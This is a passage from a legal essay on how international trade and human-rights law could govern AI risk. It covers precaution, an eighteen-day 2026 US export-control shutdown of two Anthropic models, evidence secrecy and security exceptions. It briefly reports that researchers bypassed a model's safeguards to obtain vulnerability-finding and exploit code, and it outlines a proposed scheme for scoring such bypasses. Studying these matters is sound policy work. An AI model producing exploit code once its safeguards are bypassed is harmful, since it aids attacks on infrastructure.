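Finding a court would be a further problem. The International Court of Justice could hear Argentina's case because a treaty about the river allowed it to. No AI treaty does the same, and neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. A new treaty could solve both problems for states willing to join, by expressly applying the duty to AI and naming a tribunal.

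### From precaution to a duty to regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate the risk that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. Many experts think AI might cause a catastrophe, although they do not agree on how likely it is. In a 2022 survey, more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause one this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.
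2. The precautionary principle has spread beyond the environment to public health and dangerous technologies, and has become a general principle of international law.
3. The principle can oblige a state to act, because it is part of due diligence.
4. Under human rights law, states must protect the right to life, including against private companies. They must therefore regulate AI even though the danger is uncertain.

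Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement is part of their evidence for the second step, since it extends precaution to food and health. But it only weakly supports a duty, because under it a state "may" adopt a provisional measure, and a state that does nothing does not break it. WTO tribunals have also declined to settle the principle's wider status, as the three scholars acknowledge in their footnotes. The panel in the GM case observed in 2006 that the legal debate was continuing and that no international court had authoritatively recognized precaution as a principle of general or customary law.

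Druzin and colleagues reply that the principle was always meant to protect human life as well as nature. They point to the 1972 Stockholm Declaration, which linked the environment to the right to life. That is a good reason to extend the principle to AI, but it does not show that states have agreed to do so.

Due diligence is a better basis for the argument. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised on the duties of states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. It said these states must take all appropriate measures to prevent damage if there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even where the scientific evidence is insufficient. This resembles the SPS rule that a state needs some indication of danger before it acts provisionally. If the same reasoning covered AI, evidence that permitted B to restrict M could oblige A to act. For example,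 A could not ignore a demonstration that M can write a working attack on a power company. But A would have a wide choice of "appropriate measures" and might satisfy the duty with safeguards that B thinks inadequate.

Precaution could also mean that whoever wants to release a product must prove it safe. Druzin and colleagues mention this reading but admit that it lacks sufficient international support. The International Court of Justice refused to reverse the burden of proof in the pulp mills case. A treaty could expressly reverse the burden, which would help B because A and its company have most of the evidence.

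Critics have attacked the case for precaution itself. During the debate on a California bill to regulate the most advanced models, the industry group Chamber of Progress said the bill would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction" about imagined threats. Druzin and colleagues answer that proof may come too late, and quote a Vanuatu diplomat who said of climate change in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." The comparison only partly supports their argument, because scientists could already measure rising carbon dioxide in 1991 but nobody can measure how close a model is to escaping human control.

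The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precaution can forbid every option, including doing nothing. His objection applies strongly to AI. A model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker break in, but it can also help a hospital repair its systems before an attack. Withholding the model therefore has risks too, so a duty to consider only the risks of release would be a bad rule.

AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) adds that precaution may distort regulators' priorities, stifle innovation and justify protectionism. It recommends regulating particular applications case by case, because general rules written for older kinds of AI do not suit large language models. Case-by-case regulation would work for M in hospitals, where a health regulator can set conditions, but not for criminal use, because criminals do not apply for permission.

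Protectionism is also a worry when one state complains that another's AI approvals are too lax. A state whose own AI company is behind might make such a complaint just to slow a rival. A treaty that allows these complaints would therefore need evidence rules as strict as those for refusals. With such rules, precaution is a good argument for a new treaty, but a weaker account of what the law already requires.

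### Eighteen days in June

The home state of an AI company can also harm people abroad by acting too abruptly. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on both, and Anthropic switched them off worldwide.

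Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The order barred foreign nationals from using both models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

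The government allowed some American organizations to use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after eighteen days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. While the controls were in force, Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost access (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Politicians in several European countries called for models that no foreign government could switch off.

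The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither clearly covers using a model over the internet, because the user receives answers, not the model's weights or code. Lawfare called the order the first time export controls had been enforced against access to an AI model. A customer sued on 23 June.

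Under SPS rules, the government would have had to show that the evidence supported its order. Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including weaker ones that the order did not cover. If so, the order looks inconsistent and poorly connected to the danger. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government had to respond to a bypass in a powerful model that was three days old. A provisional measure allows a government to act first and check afterwards, and eighteen days is very quick for a review.

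Britain could not have used those rules anyway, because they do not require a state to keep supplying foreigners. A new treaty could require the home state to notify other governments, give reasons and, where possible, keep hospitals connected while it investigates. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes an American agency to review the security of advanced models, with a path towards mutual recognition by allies. That might make sudden shutdowns rarer, but the home state would still make the decision.

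No treaty should entirely remove a state's ability to switch off an AI model. If criminals in state A were using a model to attack power companies in state B, B would want A to be able to switch it off at once.

### Slow disputes and harm that nobody can undo

AI companies replace their models within months, but even the dispute over sandeels took a year. The June controls would have ended well before the WTO's usual sixty days of consultations were over.

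Drafters could shorten the deadlines and keep a permanent group of panellists and technical advisers ready. They could also let states challenge a regulator's general approval practice, as in the GM moratorium ruling, instead of challenging one model at a time. If a panel found that A never assessed harm abroad, its ruling would still matter after M was no longer in use. The treaty could also extend a ruling about M to later versions unless their developer showed a relevant difference. Shorter deadlines would leave less time to hear experts in cases at least as difficult as the hormones dispute.

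Even a faster ruling may come too late, because WTO remedies address only future conduct. That limit is tolerable when delay costs ranchers some sales, but the remedies are useless if the harm has already happened, or if a developer has published a model's weights and thousands of people have copied them.

A tribunal would therefore need the power to order a temporary suspension before it decides the case. In November 2001, for example, Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to suspend Britain's authorization of a nuclear fuel plant on the Irish Sea. Less than a month later, the tribunal declined to suspend the authorization but ordered the two governments to exchange information about the risks and cooperate in dealing with them.

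How much evidence should a suspension require? Suppose that suspending M for eight weeks would cost its users and developer $160 million, and that a successful attack would cost $50 billion. The suspension would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of an attack by more than

$160 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.32 percentage points.

The treaty should therefore not require B to prove that an attack was more likely than not. But experts may be unable to tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk, and almost any frightening story could seem to meet a threshold that low. The treaty could require a demonstrated danger in the particular model, limit the suspension to a few weeks, and make a state that complained in bad faith pay for the losses. A suspension cannot recall published weights, so the treaty would also need to require notice before release.

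### Testing without a Codex

Tests of AI models are less settled than the methods behind Codex's limits on hormone residues. Small changes in the wording of a test can change a model's results, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that such tests could not yet act as a "certification" that a system is safe.

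The June episode exposed the same gap. The industry had no agreed way to grade a bypass of a model's safeguards, and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a bypass on four questions:

- How much more can a user do with it than with existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
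- How easily can someone turn it into a real attack?
- How easily can others find it?

The first question would have been useful in June, because a bypass would score low if weaker models could already do everything it allows. But companies that sell models should not make the final judgment on how dangerous their models' flaws are.

A treaty cannot make an unreliable test reliable, even if it names a body to set standards, keeps developers from controlling it and gives each standard an expiry date. For now, the standards might have to specify how to test a model without setting a general pass mark. Some tests could still rule out dangers. Scholefield and colleagues describe Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer questions about biology probably cannot help anyone make a biological weapon, while one that can answer them may still be harmless. Regulators could quickly rule out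 that danger for models that cannot answer the questions and keep expensive trials, such as seeing what untrained people achieve with the model, for those that can.

### Evidence that the other side cannot see

Europe never saw the confidential American and Canadian studies of the hormone MGA. Disputes about AI could depend on secrets much more. In November 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had given METR extensive access to internal data, but could redact anything that was not public. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

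That reason is commercial, but it may also be about safety, since faster progress elsewhere might increase the danger. If B had its own AI company, A would understandably be reluctant to give B's lawyers the same information.

Outside access was still useful. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A foreign regulator with only the public version would have found it much harder to challenge the company on that point.

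METR's arrangement with Anthropic could be a model for part of a treaty. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust. But researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. A state that lost a case on such evidence would want its own expert to examine it.

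Drafters could let each side choose security-cleared experts to study the evidence in a closed room. These experts could not work for a developer for some years afterwards. If A refused to produce evidence even there, the panel could assume that the evidence would have helped B. WTO panels can already draw such conclusions from a refusal to cooperate.

### The security exception

A state can try to escape all of these rules by invoking national security. GATT's Article XXI lets it take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations. It may also withhold information whose disclosure it considers contrary to those interests. The WTO agreement on services has a similar exception. The SPS Agreement has none of its own, and it is unclear whether GATT's exception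 covers it.

The United States maintains that each state is the judge of its own security. A WTO panel disagreed in 2019, in a case about Russian restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine. It held that a panel can check whether an emergency exists and whether the measure is plausibly connected to it. Russia won because its restrictions met both tests. In 2022 other panels found that American tariffs on steel and aluminum did not qualify for the security exception, because there was no such emergency. The United States appealed those rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members and so could not hear the appeals.

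States would often invoke the national security exception in disputes over AI, though they rarely do over food safety. State A could say that model M's development is vital to its armed forces and refuse to discuss the approval. State B could call M a threat to its power supply and refuse it without a risk assessment. The American government cited national security for the June order, and according to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the concern. Ordinary rivalry over AI would probably not count as an emergency under the 2019 ruling, but the exception also covers trade in arms and military supplies, which might include a model that excels at cyberattacks.

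States could write a narrower exception, perhaps one that requires a government to name the danger, show its evidence to a closed panel and renew the measure every ninety days. Drafting it would not be difficult, but the United States has refused to let tribunals review its security claims even over steel, and other powerful states may be no more willing to allow review over AI. A more modest treaty could let a government keep its measure on security grounds but require it to warn other states of a dangerous model and tell them how to protect themselves.
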